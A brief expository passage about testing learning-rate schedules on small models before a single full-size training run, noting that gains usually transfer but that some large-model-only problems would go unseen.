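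A team that can afford only one full-size run has to make most of its comparisons on smaller models. If a new schedule lowers the loss at several small sizes, it will probably help at full size too. But a minimum that traps only large networks would not appear in the small runs.
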